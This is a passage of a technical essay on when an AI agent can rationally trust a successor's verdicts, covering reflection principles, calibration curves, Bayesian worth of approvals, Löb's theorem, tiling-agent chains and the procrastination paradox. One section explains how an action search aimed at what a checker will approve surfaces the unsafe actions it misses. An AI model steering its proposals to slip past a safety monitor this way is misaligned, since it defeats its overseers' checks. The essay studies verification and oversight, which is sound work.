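The reflection principle makes the agent certain of R, so P(R) is 1 and P(φ and R) equals P(φ). Conditioning on R therefore leaves the agent's credence in φ at 0.95. The same is true if the interval is narrower, or if the agent conditions on anything else it is already certain of, such as "2 + 2 = 4". The mistaken agent can do the same calculation, and it will remain just as sure that valve 17 is safe.

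Philosophers call the exact version of this result, P(φ | P(φ) = x) = x, Synchronic Reflection or Self-Respect, and several have treated it as undeniable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it follows from coherence and perfect knowledge of one's own beliefs, so it holds for careful and careless reasoners alike, even though it looks like a statement of self-trust. It can change a credence only if the agent didn't know what that credence was. Critics of the principle argue that the mere fact that we hold a belief gives us no more reason to hold it than the fact that somebody else does. If they are right, an agent needs the same sort of evidence to rely on its own credences as it would need to rely on a stranger's.

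Perfect self-knowledge can even make it harder for an agent to admit that it may be wrong. Suppose its credence that an action is safe is 0.995, and it knows this. Since it is certain that it is highly confident, its credence that it is both highly confident and mistaken is the same as its credence that the action is unsafe, 0.005. It can't coherently raise the chance of such a mistake to 0.05 without becoming less confident that the action is safe.

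The philosopher Roy Sorensen described an extreme case, the "anti-expert" about a claim, who believes it when it is false and fails to believe it when it is true. A consistent person who knows exactly what they believe can never believe that they are an anti-expert. The mistaken agent is an anti-expert about every valve in the plant, and its excellent knowledge of its own credences commits it to denying this.

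### What evidence of reliability looks like

A doctor has just diagnosed an embolism when a colleague reminds her that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She already knew how confident she was in the diagnosis. The reminder is evidence about how often doctors in her state are right when they are that confident, and it gives her a reason to check the test results again.

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush describes reliability of this kind with a calibration curve. For each credence a person might have in a claim, the curve gives the objective probability that the claim is true when the person has that credence. For example, the doctor's credence might be 0.95, while diagnoses she makes with that confidence after a sleepless night have only a 0.7 chance of being correct. She can know the 0.95 through self-knowledge, but she can learn the 0.7 only from evidence about how her judgments relate to her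 patients' actual conditions. If she learns both numbers, Roush's rule tells her to lower her credence to 0.7.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists who measure calibration curves find that people tend to be overconfident when their confidence is high, but also that the curves vary with professional skill, individual traits and circumstances. If a tired doctor and a well-rested one make the same diagnosis from the same test results, the first doctor's tiredness gives the second no reason to become less confident. A calibration curve describes a particular reasoner in particular conditions, so a parent that knew its own curve perfectly would still have to find out its successor's.

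### What trust in a separate reasoner needs

When the trust schema is about an agent's own credences, the agent learns nothing from its condition because it already knows those credences. Replacing the inner P with the successor's Q gives P(φ | Q(φ) ≥ p) ≥ p, and the parent can learn something from this condition. However, the reflection principle only requires the parent's symbol for P to match the actual values of P, and doesn't constrain its symbol for Q. So a parent can know all its own credences and still be certain that the successor's credence in "valve 17 is safe" is 0.2 when it is really 0.99.

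If the parent wants to derive the schema from what it knows about the successor, it needs grounds for four premises:

1. The parent has a correct account of what the successor computes.
2. The parent can translate the successor's conclusions into its own language.
3. The successor starts from accurate premises and sensor readings.
4. The successor's high credences are usually right on the class of question at hand.

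To know what the successor computes, the parent must know its source code, that the plant's computer runs that code, and that the number the successor reports is a credence. A program can print "0.99" beside an action because the action resembles 99 per cent of the actions in its memory, which is not a credence.

The need for translation is easy to miss because the schema uses φ both for the parent's own sentence about the plant and, inside Q, for a sentence in the successor's language. If we write the successor's sentence as φ*, the schema becomes P(φ | Q(φ*) ≥ p) ≥ p. Suppose the successor uses "safe" to mean that the pressure will stay below 40 bar for the next hour, while the parent uses it to mean that nothing will explode. The successor could be right about the pressure every time, and the plant could still explode two hours later. The parent can easily infer φ from φ* if the two agents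 share a language and use its words in the same way. Otherwise it needs a separate reason to believe that φ is true whenever φ* is. Even a perfect translation only preserves truth, so if φ* is false, φ may be false too.

Accurate premises and sensors matter because good reasoning can't make up for bad input. If a pressure gauge has jammed at 12 bar, the successor may reason correctly from that reading and conclude that it can open the valve. The parent could check every step of the argument without finding an error.

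The last premise mentions a class of question because good overall reliability can hide poor reliability where it matters most. Suppose the successor has approved 1,000 actions. Of these, 960 were routine adjustments, of which 950 were safe, and 40 were emergency shutdowns, of which only 28 were safe. The successor's approvals were right 97.8 per cent of the time overall, but 70 per cent of the time in emergencies. A parent deciding whether to rely on the successor in an emergency should use the 70 per cent figure.

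A good enough track record could partly replace the other premises. If actions the successor labels "safe" nearly always turn out harmless, the parent can rely on the label without knowing how the successor produces it or exactly what it means. But the record covers only conditions that have already occurred. To expect the same success with new valves, new sensors or harder questions, the parent needs some reason to think the changes don't matter. It would look for that reason in the account of the successor's computations, language and inputs.

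The parent must also score the record against what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable. He judges whether each of his past diagnoses was right by how confident he is in it, ends up with an excellent record, and concludes that he is reliable. A parent would make the same mistake if it asked the successor which of the successor's earlier verdicts had been correct.

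### How much should an approval count?

Suppose that 90 per cent of the actions proposed at the plant are safe, so the parent's credence that a proposed action is safe is 0.9. The successor checks each proposal. It passes 99 per cent of the safe actions and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. If it approves an action, Bayes' theorem gives the parent's new credence:

P(safe | approved) = (0.99 × 0.9) / (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.891 / 0.911 ≈ 0.978.

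Of 1,000 proposed actions, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. The successor approves 891 of the safe actions and 20 of the unsafe ones, so about one in 46 of the 911 approved actions is unsafe. Approval is good evidence of safety, because a safe action is almost five times as likely to be approved as an unsafe one.

Now suppose that the actions reach the successor through a search for unusual and profitable ways to run the plant, and only half of the actions it finds are safe. The successor checks them exactly as before:

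P(safe | approved) = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.495 / 0.595 ≈ 0.832.

About one approved action in six is now unsafe. An action that the search selected and the successor approved is less likely to be safe than an ordinary unchecked proposal. The successor's judgment is no worse than before, but the search has selected more dangerous actions for it to judge.

A search can do more damage if it looks for actions the successor will approve, because it will tend to find the unsafe ones that the successor fails to recognise. If half the proposals are still safe but the successor now approves 80 per cent of the unsafe ones, its approval gives the parent a credence of only about 0.553 that an action is safe.

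Finally, suppose that 90 per cent of the proposals are again safe, but the successor approves safe and unsafe actions equally often, say 99 per cent of each. The parent's credence that an action is safe then stays at 0.9 whether the successor approves or rejects it. The successor's verdicts would be useless to the parent even if it were coherent, reported its credences with perfect accuracy and had no hesitation about any of them.

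In every case, the parent knows its credence before and after the approval as precisely as it likes. But whether the approval is useful depends on numbers that describe the successor and the search, and the parent can't find those numbers by examining its own mind. If it doesn't know about the search for unusual actions, it will move to a credence of 0.978 when the correct credence is 0.832, even though it knows its own credence precisely.

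These figures also let us test the trust schema. Suppose the successor approves an action whenever its credence that the action is safe is at least 0.95. The schema holds at this threshold for ordinary proposals, since the parent's credence after an approval is 0.978, but it fails for the search for unusual actions. If the threshold were 0.99 and the pass rates were the same, the schema would fail even for ordinary proposals. It would then hold only if at least 95.2 per cent of the proposals submitted for checking were safe. A parent can therefore learn a good deal from a successor without accepting its credences as stated.

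A successor that is right 97.8 per cent of the time would not meet the standard of the proof-based models, although many parent agents would reasonably prefer it to having no check at all. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm an unsafe action would do, and it probably isn't for a plant that could explode.

The parent also needs evidence for the pass rates, and the rate for unsafe actions is hard to establish. Suppose it tests the successor on 30 actions that it knows to be unsafe, and the successor rejects them all. A successor that passed 10 per cent of unsafe actions would still have about a 4 per cent chance of rejecting all 30. The parent has also chosen test actions whose safety it can determine for itself, but it wants the successor to judge actions that it can't assess.

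### Does a successor inherit its parent's reliability?

A parent that designs its own successor is in a better position than someone who comes across an unfamiliar machine, because it has chosen the successor's axioms, methods and goals by its own standards. One might therefore argue that if the parent is reliable, its successor will be too.

The argument works only if the parent is reliable, and the parent's knowledge of its own credences doesn't show that it is. The mistaken agent could make the same argument, and any faithful copy it built of itself would be wrong about all 20 valves.

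Suppose the parent is in fact reliable. If it made no mistakes in building the successor, it has good grounds for the first premise on the list, a correct account of what the successor computes. If it gave the successor the parent's own language, it also has most of the translation. But some sentences change their meaning when another agent uses them. "My credence in this is above 0.9" refers to P when the parent uses it and to Q when the successor does, and "my next action is safe" can be true of the parent and false of the successor.

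The argument assumes that the successor will have accurate sensors and work in conditions as favorable as the parent's. The philosopher David Christensen's example of a pilot shows why this assumption matters. At 10,500 feet, she calculates that she has enough fuel to fly another 50 miles, then remembers that a lack of oxygen can impair people's judgment without their noticing. This gives her a reason to recheck her answer that a colleague on the ground would not have, even after doing the same calculation from the same instrument readings.

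Even a person's own later conclusions can be unreliable. Under van Fraassen's Reflection principle, a person's present credence should match their expected future credence. Critics of the principle cite Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would entrance him and so had good reason, before he heard it, to disregard whatever he would conclude while listening.

The argument also assumes that the parent's reliability extends to the questions the successor will face. This is the argument's weakest point, because a parent usually builds a more capable successor to answer questions that are too hard for the parent. The parent's record on easier questions may be weak evidence of its reliability on harder ones. Given the Vingean principle, the parent also cannot make up for this weak evidence by predicting the successor's decisions and checking them one by one.

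The argument from inheritance works best for an exact copy that has the parent's evidence and handles the parent's usual questions. But such a copy would approve the same actions as the parent, so if the parent has already judged an action, it can predict the copy's verdict, and conditioning on that verdict leaves its credence unchanged. The copy could save the parent work or take over when the parent is busy, but it couldn't correct the parent's mistakes. To correct them, a successor would need better sensors, more evidence or better methods, and the parent would then need evidence of how those changes affect the rates at which the successor approves safe and unsafe actions.

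## Where does Löb's theorem return when the successor is a separate system?

A successor that can correct its parent's mistakes will usually reason differently from its parent. A proof-based parent can still face the Löbian obstacle when the successor has different axioms. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, and it also applies to the successor's proofs once the parent knows that the successor can prove everything the parent can.

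### The transfer argument

Let T be the parent's theory and S the successor's. Write □ₜφ for "T proves φ" and □ₛφ for "S proves φ". T trusts S about φ if T proves □ₛφ → φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper on estimating mathematical quantities without proofs, formalises one proof system's trust in another this way. Suppose T trusts S about φ and can also prove that S proves everything T proves.

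1. Since S is at least as strong as T, T proves □ₜφ → □ₛφ.
2. Since T trusts S about φ, T proves □ₛφ → φ.
3. From steps 1 and 2, T proves □ₜφ → φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ.

If φ is "valve 17 is safe", the parent can trust the successor about valve 17 only if the parent can already prove that the valve is safe. This holds whatever S's axioms are and however the successor searches for proofs. For example, a parent that reasons in Peano Arithmetic can prove that set theory proves every theorem of Peano Arithmetic. The parent can therefore trust a set-theoretic successor about an arithmetical claim only if it can already prove that claim.

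The argument depends on what the parent can prove about the successor's strength, so it sometimes helps if the parent can't prove much. Suppose that before the successor's verifier accepts a proof of φ in Peano Arithmetic, it checks every proof of the same length or shorter and rejects φ if one of them proves "not φ". Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so the verifier never finds a conflicting proof and accepts exactly the theorems of Peano Arithmetic. A parent that reasons in Peano Arithmetic can still prove that this verifier never accepts "0 = 1". There is a short proof that 0 is not 1, so the verifier would reject any proof of "0 = 1" at least that long, and the parent can check the shorter ones individually. The transfer argument doesn't apply because the parent can't prove that the verifier accepts everything Peano Arithmetic proves.

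This trust doesn't help the parent run the plant, since it concerns a sentence the parent already knows to be false. The parent also can't extend this trust to all sentences. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence N equivalent to "S does not prove N". Suppose T trusts S about N.

1. T proves that if S proves N, then N is true, which means that S does not prove N.
2. A claim that implies its own negation is false, so T proves that S does not prove N.
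3. N says just this, so T proves N.
4. If S proved N as well, T could confirm that by checking the proof, and T would contradict itself.

So if T is consistent, T proves N and S doesn't. A consistent parent that trusts its successor about every sentence can prove at least one thing that the successor can't, even if the parent doesn't know how strong the successor is.

### Two reasoners that vouch for each other

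Suppose two controllers run the plant, one for pressure and one for temperature, and each has to act on the other's verdicts. If their theories T and S each prove the other sound, both theories are inconsistent, even if neither is stronger than the other.

1. S trusts T about "0 = 1", and S proves that 0 is not 1, so S proves that T is consistent.
2. T can check that proof, so T proves that S proves that T is consistent.
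3. T trusts S about this claim, so T proves that T is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is inconsistent. The same argument with the names exchanged shows that S is too.

The controllers can't avoid this by proving only each other's consistency. If T were inconsistent, S could check the contradiction and prove T inconsistent. But S also proves that T is consistent, so S would be inconsistent too. T can carry out this argument and also proves that S is consistent, so T again proves its own consistency. Adding more controllers doesn't help. If A proves B consistent, B proves C consistent and C proves A consistent, the same reasoning lets A prove its own consistency.

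### A theorem prover with the same axioms

The LessWrong post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes a simpler case. An AI that reasons in Peano Arithmetic finds an automated theorem prover in its environment and establishes that the prover also uses Peano Arithmetic. The prover's screen shows a lemma, A, that the AI would find very useful. The AI can prove that A has a proof, but by Löb's theorem this doesn't allow it to conclude A, even though it would accept A if it had checked the proof itself.

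The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested changing the rule for action instead of the logic. Under his rule, the AI may take an action if it has proved that the action is safe, or that this is provable, or that it is provable that this is provable, and so on. Suppose the AI can prove that A would make action X safe, and can also prove that A is provable. It can then prove that "X is safe" is provable. Weaver's rule lets it take action X even though it has proved neither A nor "X is safe". If Peano Arithmetic is sound, the rule adds no risk, because anything Peano Arithmetic proves to be provable has a proof.

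The difficulty returns if the prover adopts the same relaxed standard and shows A whenever it has a proof of A with any number of "it is provable that" layers. The AI then knows that some number of layers would be enough, but the rule requires a particular number and the AI doesn't know which. The post gives an example of why it may be sensible not to accept A in this case. A young mathematician relies on a theorem because her thesis advisor told her it was true, and the advisor heard it from her own advisor, and so on through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has checked that the person before them reasons soundly, but nobody has proved the theorem. If this were a valid reason to believe the theorem, the same kind of chain could justify believing that 0 = 1.

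The prover can prevent this by showing the number of layers along with A. If it relied on another prover that showed 1,584 layers, it must show at least 1,585. The numbers fall as we trace the claim back, so we eventually reach a prover that proved A without relying on another.

A parent is worse off than the AI at the screen because the successor hasn't shown it anything yet. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Weaver pointed out that approving one action on the strength of another agent's judgment is easier than giving that agent general permission to act, which requires the parent to affirm every judgment the other agent might make. The parent could limit the number of layers the successor may use, but it would need a higher limit for itself, and a long enough chain of successors would exhaust any finite limit.

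One reader of *Naturalistic trust among AIs* objected that even a tiny chance of error in the theorem prover would ruin both the Löbian argument and Weaver's repair. According to the reply, a real reasoner would indeed have to use probabilities, and the problems might then disappear, but there was no overwhelming reason to expect this. One of the problems remains in a different form.

### A sentence about the successor's credence

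The derivation that follows is our own, but it needs only the diagonal lemma and the definition of conditional probability. Suppose the parent's language has an expression for Q, the successor's credence. Choose a threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, and let D be a sentence equivalent to Q(D) < p, or "the successor's credence in D is below p". The parent is certain of this equivalence. If it deferred to the successor on both sides of the threshold, it would satisfy two conditions:

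- P(D | Q(D) ≥ p) ≥ p
- P(D | Q(D) < p) ≤ p

The upper condition is the trust schema for D. The lower condition requires the parent not to be confident when the successor isn't.

No coherent parent satisfies both conditions. If Q(D) is at least p, D is false, so the conditional credence in the upper condition is 0, which is below p. If Q(D) is below p, D is true, so the conditional credence in the lower condition is 1, which is above p. A conditional credence is defined only if the parent gives some credence to the proposition it conditions on. The parent could therefore avoid violating the upper condition by giving no credence to Q(D) ≥ p, or the lower one by giving no credence to Q(D) < p, but it can't do both because those two credences add up to 1.

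The successor's quality is irrelevant. Suppose p is 0.9. If the successor's credence in D is 0.95, D is false, and if its credence is 0.85, D is true. A parent that reads the successor's code and works out its credence will know whether D is true, so it would be foolish to defer to the successor about D. It is therefore a mistake to require the parent to defer on every sentence it can express.

A parent that only wants to rely on approvals might give up the lower condition. To keep the upper one, it must be certain that the successor's credence in D is below p, which makes it certain of D. Suppose the parent also expects the successor to keep its certainties, so that whenever the parent is certain of φ, it is certain that Q(φ) ≥ p. Since it is certain of D, it must then be certain that Q(D) ≥ p, which contradicts D. This is close to the transfer argument. A coherent parent can't accept the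 trust schema for every sentence and also count on the successor to be confident of everything the parent is certain of.

### What slack and gradual thresholds cost

Slack avoids the contradiction by leaving a gap around the threshold. Suppose p is 0.9 and the parent commits to defer only when the successor's credence is at least 0.91 or at most 0.89. The parent can then be certain that Q(D) lies between these values, so that neither condition applies, and it may well be right. A successor that satisfies the probabilistic reflection principle would have a credence of exactly 0.9 in D, just as Yudkowsky's agent had a credence of 0.3 in the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". However, the parent gets no guidance from credences inside the gap, which can be as narrow as we like but can't disappear.

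A gradual threshold gives the parent some guidance even there. Suppose the successor's chance of approving a sentence rises steadily from 0 at a credence of 0.89 to 1 at a credence of 0.91. At 0.9 it approves half the time. The parent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Q(D) is 0.8999, which would make D true, and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.9, which would make D false. The chance of approval is 0.495 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so

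P(D | approved) = (0.9 × 0.495) / (0.9 × 0.495 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.4455 / 0.4955 ≈ 0.899,

P(D | not approved) = (0.9 × 0.505) / (0.9 × 0.505 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.4545 / 0.5045 ≈ 0.901.

Both conditions now hold to within about a thousandth, because the parent learns almost nothing from an approval about which side of 0.9 the credence is on. But an approval no longer guarantees a credence of at least 0.9, since the successor would approve a quarter of the actions to which it gives a credence of 0.895.

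The calculation also relies on the parent not knowing Q(D) to four decimal places. When an agent thinks about its own credences, the probabilistic reflection principle supplies this uncertainty. When the successor is a separate machine, the parent may be able to read the number from the successor's memory. If it reads 0.8999, it becomes certain of D and should stop deferring to the successor about D.

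So the obstacle is Löb's theorem when verdicts are proofs, and D when they are credences with a sharp threshold. Löb's theorem is a much more serious obstacle, because a proof-based parent runs into it when considering the valves themselves. A credence-based parent can refuse to defer about D and still defer about valves.

### Are ordinary claims enough?

Someone running a chemical plant may reply that the parent needs to trust only ordinary verdicts, such as "this action is safe", and that nobody needs the successor's opinion of D.

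This restriction doesn't help with proofs, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately, including ordinary ones. If the parent knows that the successor is at least as strong as itself, the transfer argument extends this result to the successor's verdicts.

The restriction works much better for credences. Suppose the parent believes that the successor gives each action a credence of either 0.95 or 0.2 of being safe, and that 95 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second are in fact safe. These beliefs are coherent, and they satisfy the trust schema at any threshold up to 0.95. The parent still needs evidence for them, but no theorem rules them out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* tentatively reaches a similar view of "heuristic estimators", which would revise their estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. An estimator that trusted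 itself would raise its estimate of a quantity after learning only that an argument for a higher estimate exists. According to the paper, Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but a proper investigation would require a clearer idea of how such an estimator would work.

The restriction requires the parent to know which claims are ordinary, and this may not be clear from their wording. Suppose an emergency crew stands by when valve 17 is due to open, unless the successor's credence that opening it is safe is at least 0.9. Suppose also that opening the valve is safe if and only if the crew is there. Then "Opening valve 17 is safe" is true exactly when the successor's credence in it is below 0.9. This makes it equivalent to a sentence like D, although nobody used the diagonal lemma to construct it.

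Suppose the plant's successor proposes to build a third machine, R, and judges that doing so is safe. R will open valves that it judges safe to open, so the proposal is safe only if those later judgments are good enough. If R may build machines too, its judgments about them also matter. Although the successor's verdict looks like an ordinary one, the parent can't evaluate it without some view about verdicts that R and its descendants haven't yet reached.

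If the agents rely on proofs, the original obstacle returns one generation later. Even if the parent has stronger axioms and can vouch for all the successor's verdicts about valves, the successor can't vouch in the same way for a system R that reasons in the successor's own theory. No such impossibility arises with credences, but the parent needs a different sort of evidence, because a successor that has been right about a thousand valves may be a poor judge of other reasoners.

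The parent could forbid the successor to build anything. Weaver considered a stricter rule, under which the successor takes no actions and only helps prove theorems. For a machine that rewrites itself, he suggested that the counterpart might be to limit which parts of its code it may change. Either ban keeps the successor's verdicts closer to ordinary claims. A controller that only opens valves could still be very useful, but a ban on building would rule out the series of self-improving agents that the theory was meant to describe.

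### Keeping the belief in soundness outside the logic

Another LessWrong post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, argues that there was never a real problem. The symbols of a formal logic L have no meaning of their own, so an agent needs a semantics, a map from formulas to things in its environment. Whether proofs in L lead to true conclusions depends on this map, and manipulating symbols can't establish that the map is right. A chess program whose rules omit castling will be wrong about what its opponent can do, even if it reasons correctly from those rules.

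According to the post, every agent must therefore hold a belief outside L that L is sound. People do this all the time. The belief applies to any proof in L, whoever produced it, so the agent can delegate proofs to a more powerful subordinate and expect the results to hold. The agent should start out less than certain, test its belief against experience, and change its logic or its semantics when a prediction fails.

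A commenter objected that this only produces a new system, L′, whose axioms imply that L is sound but not that L′ is. An agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use L, but it can't trust agents that use L′, including itself. The post had claimed that writing such beliefs into a larger logic would automatically make that logic inconsistent, but the commenter pointed out that this happens only if the added axiom also covers the larger logic. Adding "L is sound" is harmless if L is in fact sound, but adding "L together with this axiom is sound" generally isn't.

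The objection depends on a distinction between the logic an agent uses to decide what to do and the logic it believes to be sound. For a consistent proof-based agent, these can't be the same. If the parent's belief that L is sound affects its decisions, it is using L′, and it can approve only a successor that uses a weaker logic. If the belief doesn't affect its decisions, the parent can't infer "this action serves the goal" from "L proves that this action serves the goal", so it won't build the successor.

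The post's author answered that the subordinate doesn't need to believe that L is sound, as long as it acts only on proofs in L. This works for a subordinate that only turns valves, but one that wants to build another machine like itself must justify trusting proofs in L, and for that it needs to believe that L is sound. The post is right that confidence in a logic has to come from outside that logic, but it doesn't describe an agent that can act on this confidence and also approve building another agent like itself.

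### Giving up introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* changes the axioms instead. Its author, Seth Ahrenbach, wanted logics of knowledge and belief for agents that can understand self-referential sentences. He drops positive introspection, the principle that if an agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ, and its counterpart for belief. Positive introspection corresponds to condition (C) in Löb's proof. He also drops negative introspection, the principle that if an agent doesn't know φ, it knows that it doesn't, because positive introspection follows from it in the standard logics.

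Ahrenbach keeps the axioms that whatever an agent knows is true, that it believes whatever it knows, and that it never believes a contradiction. He also keeps the rule of necessitation, under which an agent knows every theorem of the logic. He adds a requirement called Reasonable Belief: an agent that believes φ doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. A weaker alternative, Supported Belief, requires only that it doesn't *know* that it fails to know φ. He rejects a stronger version, in which the agent believes that all its beliefs are knowledge, because it would imply positive introspection for belief and Löb's theorem would return.

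Ahrenbach's agent may not know what it believes. He considers this more realistic for human-like agents, and it probably is. This is nearly the reverse of the approach taken by Christiano and his colleagues, whose agent knows its credences to within any margin of error, but not exactly.

His logics have trouble with the self-referential sentences they are supposed to handle. Let M be the sentence "I do not know M".

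1. Whatever the agent knows is true, so if it knows M, then M is true and it doesn't know M.
2. It follows that the agent doesn't know M.
3. M is therefore true, and the logic has proved it.
4. The agent knows every theorem of the logic, so it knows M, which contradicts step 2.

Philosophers call this the knower paradox. It has the same structure as the argument about N, with one agent in both roles, and it doesn't use introspection. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from his axioms, but his logics still become inconsistent once their language contains M. He could exclude such sentences, but he criticises other logics for needing to do that. Otherwise he would have to weaken the rule of necessitation, or the truth axiom and at least one other axiom.

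Weakening the truth axiom alone wouldn't be enough, because Reasonable Belief leads to the same contradiction. An agent that believes M also believes that it doesn't know M, which Reasonable Belief rules out. The logic therefore proves that the agent doesn't believe M. Since the agent believes whatever it knows, it doesn't know M either, so the logic has proved M. By necessitation the agent then knows M, and so believes it after all. Supported Belief leads to a contradiction in much the same way.

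Even a repaired version would leave most of the parent's problem unsolved, because Ahrenbach's axioms relate each agent's beliefs only to its own knowledge. If the parent could establish that the successor *knows* valve 17 is safe, the truth axiom would imply that it is safe. But by reading the successor's code, the parent learns only what the successor will believe. Reasonable Belief adds that the successor doesn't believe it lacks knowledge. The mistaken agent with the reversed list of valves could meet that requirement and still turn valve 17.

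## Can trust last through a long chain of successors?

A successor that improves itself or builds other machines also becomes a parent. If each proof-based parent can trust only a successor with weaker axioms, the chain eventually stops.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives an example of a chain of trust that runs out. Let Z₀ be standard set theory. Let Z₁ be Z₀ plus the statement "if Z₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ, let Z₂ add the same statements about Z₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in Z₇ can approve a successor that reasons in Z₆, which can approve one that reasons in Z₅. The chain reaches Z₀ after seven rewrites, or after seven nights if leaving itself switched on overnight counts as building a successor. The last agent can still take other actions that it can prove safe, but it can't approve a successor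 by this method.

Starting from a stronger theory delays the end of the chain but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the first agent's theory combines all of Z₀, Z₁, Z₂ and so on. It can then approve a successor at any numbered level, even the billionth, but each successor after that must have a lower number, so the chain ends. Logicians can extend the list with infinite ordinals, which come after all the counting numbers, but every descending sequence of ordinals is also finite.

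### Theories that seem to rest on a last one

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents includes two ways to keep the chain going. The first uses an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which proves the next one sound. Tₙ consists of Peano Arithmetic plus, for every φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

Let ψ(n) be the condition "the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF)". For any particular n, Peano Arithmetic can prove or disprove ψ(n) by a mechanical calculation. It proves that 5 encodes no such proof, so T₅ proves that T₆ is sound. If ZF is consistent, Peano Arithmetic can prove the same of every other number, and every agent in the chain can approve the next.

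The condition keeps the theories consistent, even though it always holds, as Fallenstein showed for a closely related sequence in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. If ZF were inconsistent and 1,000 were the first number to encode a contradiction, the extra axioms of T₁₀₀₀ would have a false condition and add nothing to Peano Arithmetic. T₉₉₉ would add only the claim that Peano Arithmetic is sound, T₉₉₈ would add the claim that T₉₉₉ is sound, and so on down to T₀. All of these theories would be true. This reasoning can be carried out in ZF, so ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.

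Suppose T₀ is inconsistent. ZF could prove this, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent ZF could do that. So T₀ is consistent if ZF is, and so are the later theories, because T₀ proves everything they prove.

The drawback is that every agent in the chain falsely believes that ZF is inconsistent. We can derive this with Löb's theorem. Let I be the sentence "ZF is inconsistent", and suppose Peano Arithmetic proves that every theory in the sequence proves I.

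1. Tₙ contains Peano Arithmetic, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves I.
2. If ψ(n) holds, the extra axiom of Tₙ says that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so I is true.
3. If ψ(n) fails, n encodes a contradiction in ZF, so I is again true.
4. Tₙ can combine these two cases, so Tₙ proves I.

This argument can be formalized in Peano Arithmetic for all n at once. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves that if "every Tₙ proves I" is provable, then every Tₙ does prove I. By Löb's theorem, it proves that every Tₙ proves I.

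In effect, each agent believes that the chain of trust rests on a last theory somewhere below it, at the first number that encodes a contradiction in ZF. No such number exists, so an agent that waited for a computer to find one before closing a valve would wait forever.

### Safety for κ steps

The second repair is due to Fallenstein and keeps the same theory for every generation. The language gets a new symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the theory doesn't specify. The theory, which we can call K, contains Peano Arithmetic and the following axiom for every sentence φ(κ):

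*If κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.*

An agent may rely on a proof in K, but it must then subtract one from κ. Each agent acts only if it can prove that its action leads to no explosion for the next κ steps. Suppose the parent wants to build a successor that follows this rule and takes over after one step.

1. The successor will act only if K proves that the action is safe for κ steps from then.
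2. If κ is above 0, the axiom tells the parent that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. The parent checks that its own step causes no explosion. Together with the successor's κ − 1 steps, this makes κ safe steps.
4. If κ is 0, there are no steps to worry about.

The parent has met its own standard, and the successor can use the same argument about the next machine. The axioms never weaken.

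K also has no false beliefs about ordinary arithmetic. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, because they apply only when κ > 0. If κ is 1, they require that everything K proves be true when κ is 0, which we have just established. The same argument extends from κ = 1 to κ = 2, and so on for every whole number. So if K proves that a design is safe for κ steps, we can replace κ with a million, or any other whole number, and be confident of the result.

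The agent can't make that replacement, because it can't even prove that κ is above 0. If it could, the axiom would let it prove "if K proves φ, then φ" for every φ that doesn't mention κ, and by Löb's theorem K would be inconsistent. As far as the agent can prove, "safe for κ steps" may mean safe for no steps. It still builds safe successors, but only people who reason outside K can explain why the guarantee is worth having. The method also requires a goal we can divide into steps, such as avoiding an explosion today, tomorrow and the day after.

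### The button that nobody presses

Some goals don't divide up like this. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants someone to press a certain button and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces the same choice the next day. It reasons about waiting as follows:

1. If I wait, tomorrow's agent will either press the button or wait.
2. If it presses the button, the goal is met.
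3. If it waits, it will have proved that someone will press the button later.
4. Whatever it proves is true.
5. So someone will press the button in either case, and I can wait.

The agent waits. Each day's successor follows the same argument and waits too, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

Step 4 is the trust schema. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory can't prove the schema for a successor with the same axioms, so it can't justify waiting and has to press the button. The Löbian obstacle, which seemed only to harm the agent in the chemical plant, protects it here. Fallenstein and Soares concluded that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

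The two repairs give different results on this test. In the sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each agent can prove that the next theory is sound, so every agent can justify waiting and the button may never be pressed. In the repair that uses κ, an agent that wants someone to press the button eventually can complete step 4 only if κ is above 0. The agent can't prove that, so it presses the button itself.

### The Procrastination Theorem

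In a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Yudkowsky reported a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extends Peano Arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only non-standard models, so none is true of the ordinary whole numbers. The first repair's false belief was therefore unavoidable, whatever the choice of ψ.

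The button example gives a short proof. Number the agents 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let agent i reason in Tᵢ. Agent i presses the button unless Tᵢ proves that a later agent will press it. This rule refers to proofs about itself, but the diagonal lemma lets us write it in arithmetic, provided that arithmetic can describe the series, as it can for any series that a computer could generate.

1. Tᵢ proves that agent i + 1 either presses the button or has a proof in Tᵢ₊₁ that some agent after it will.
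2. Tᵢ also proves that Tᵢ₊₁ is sound, so in the second case some agent after i + 1 does press it.
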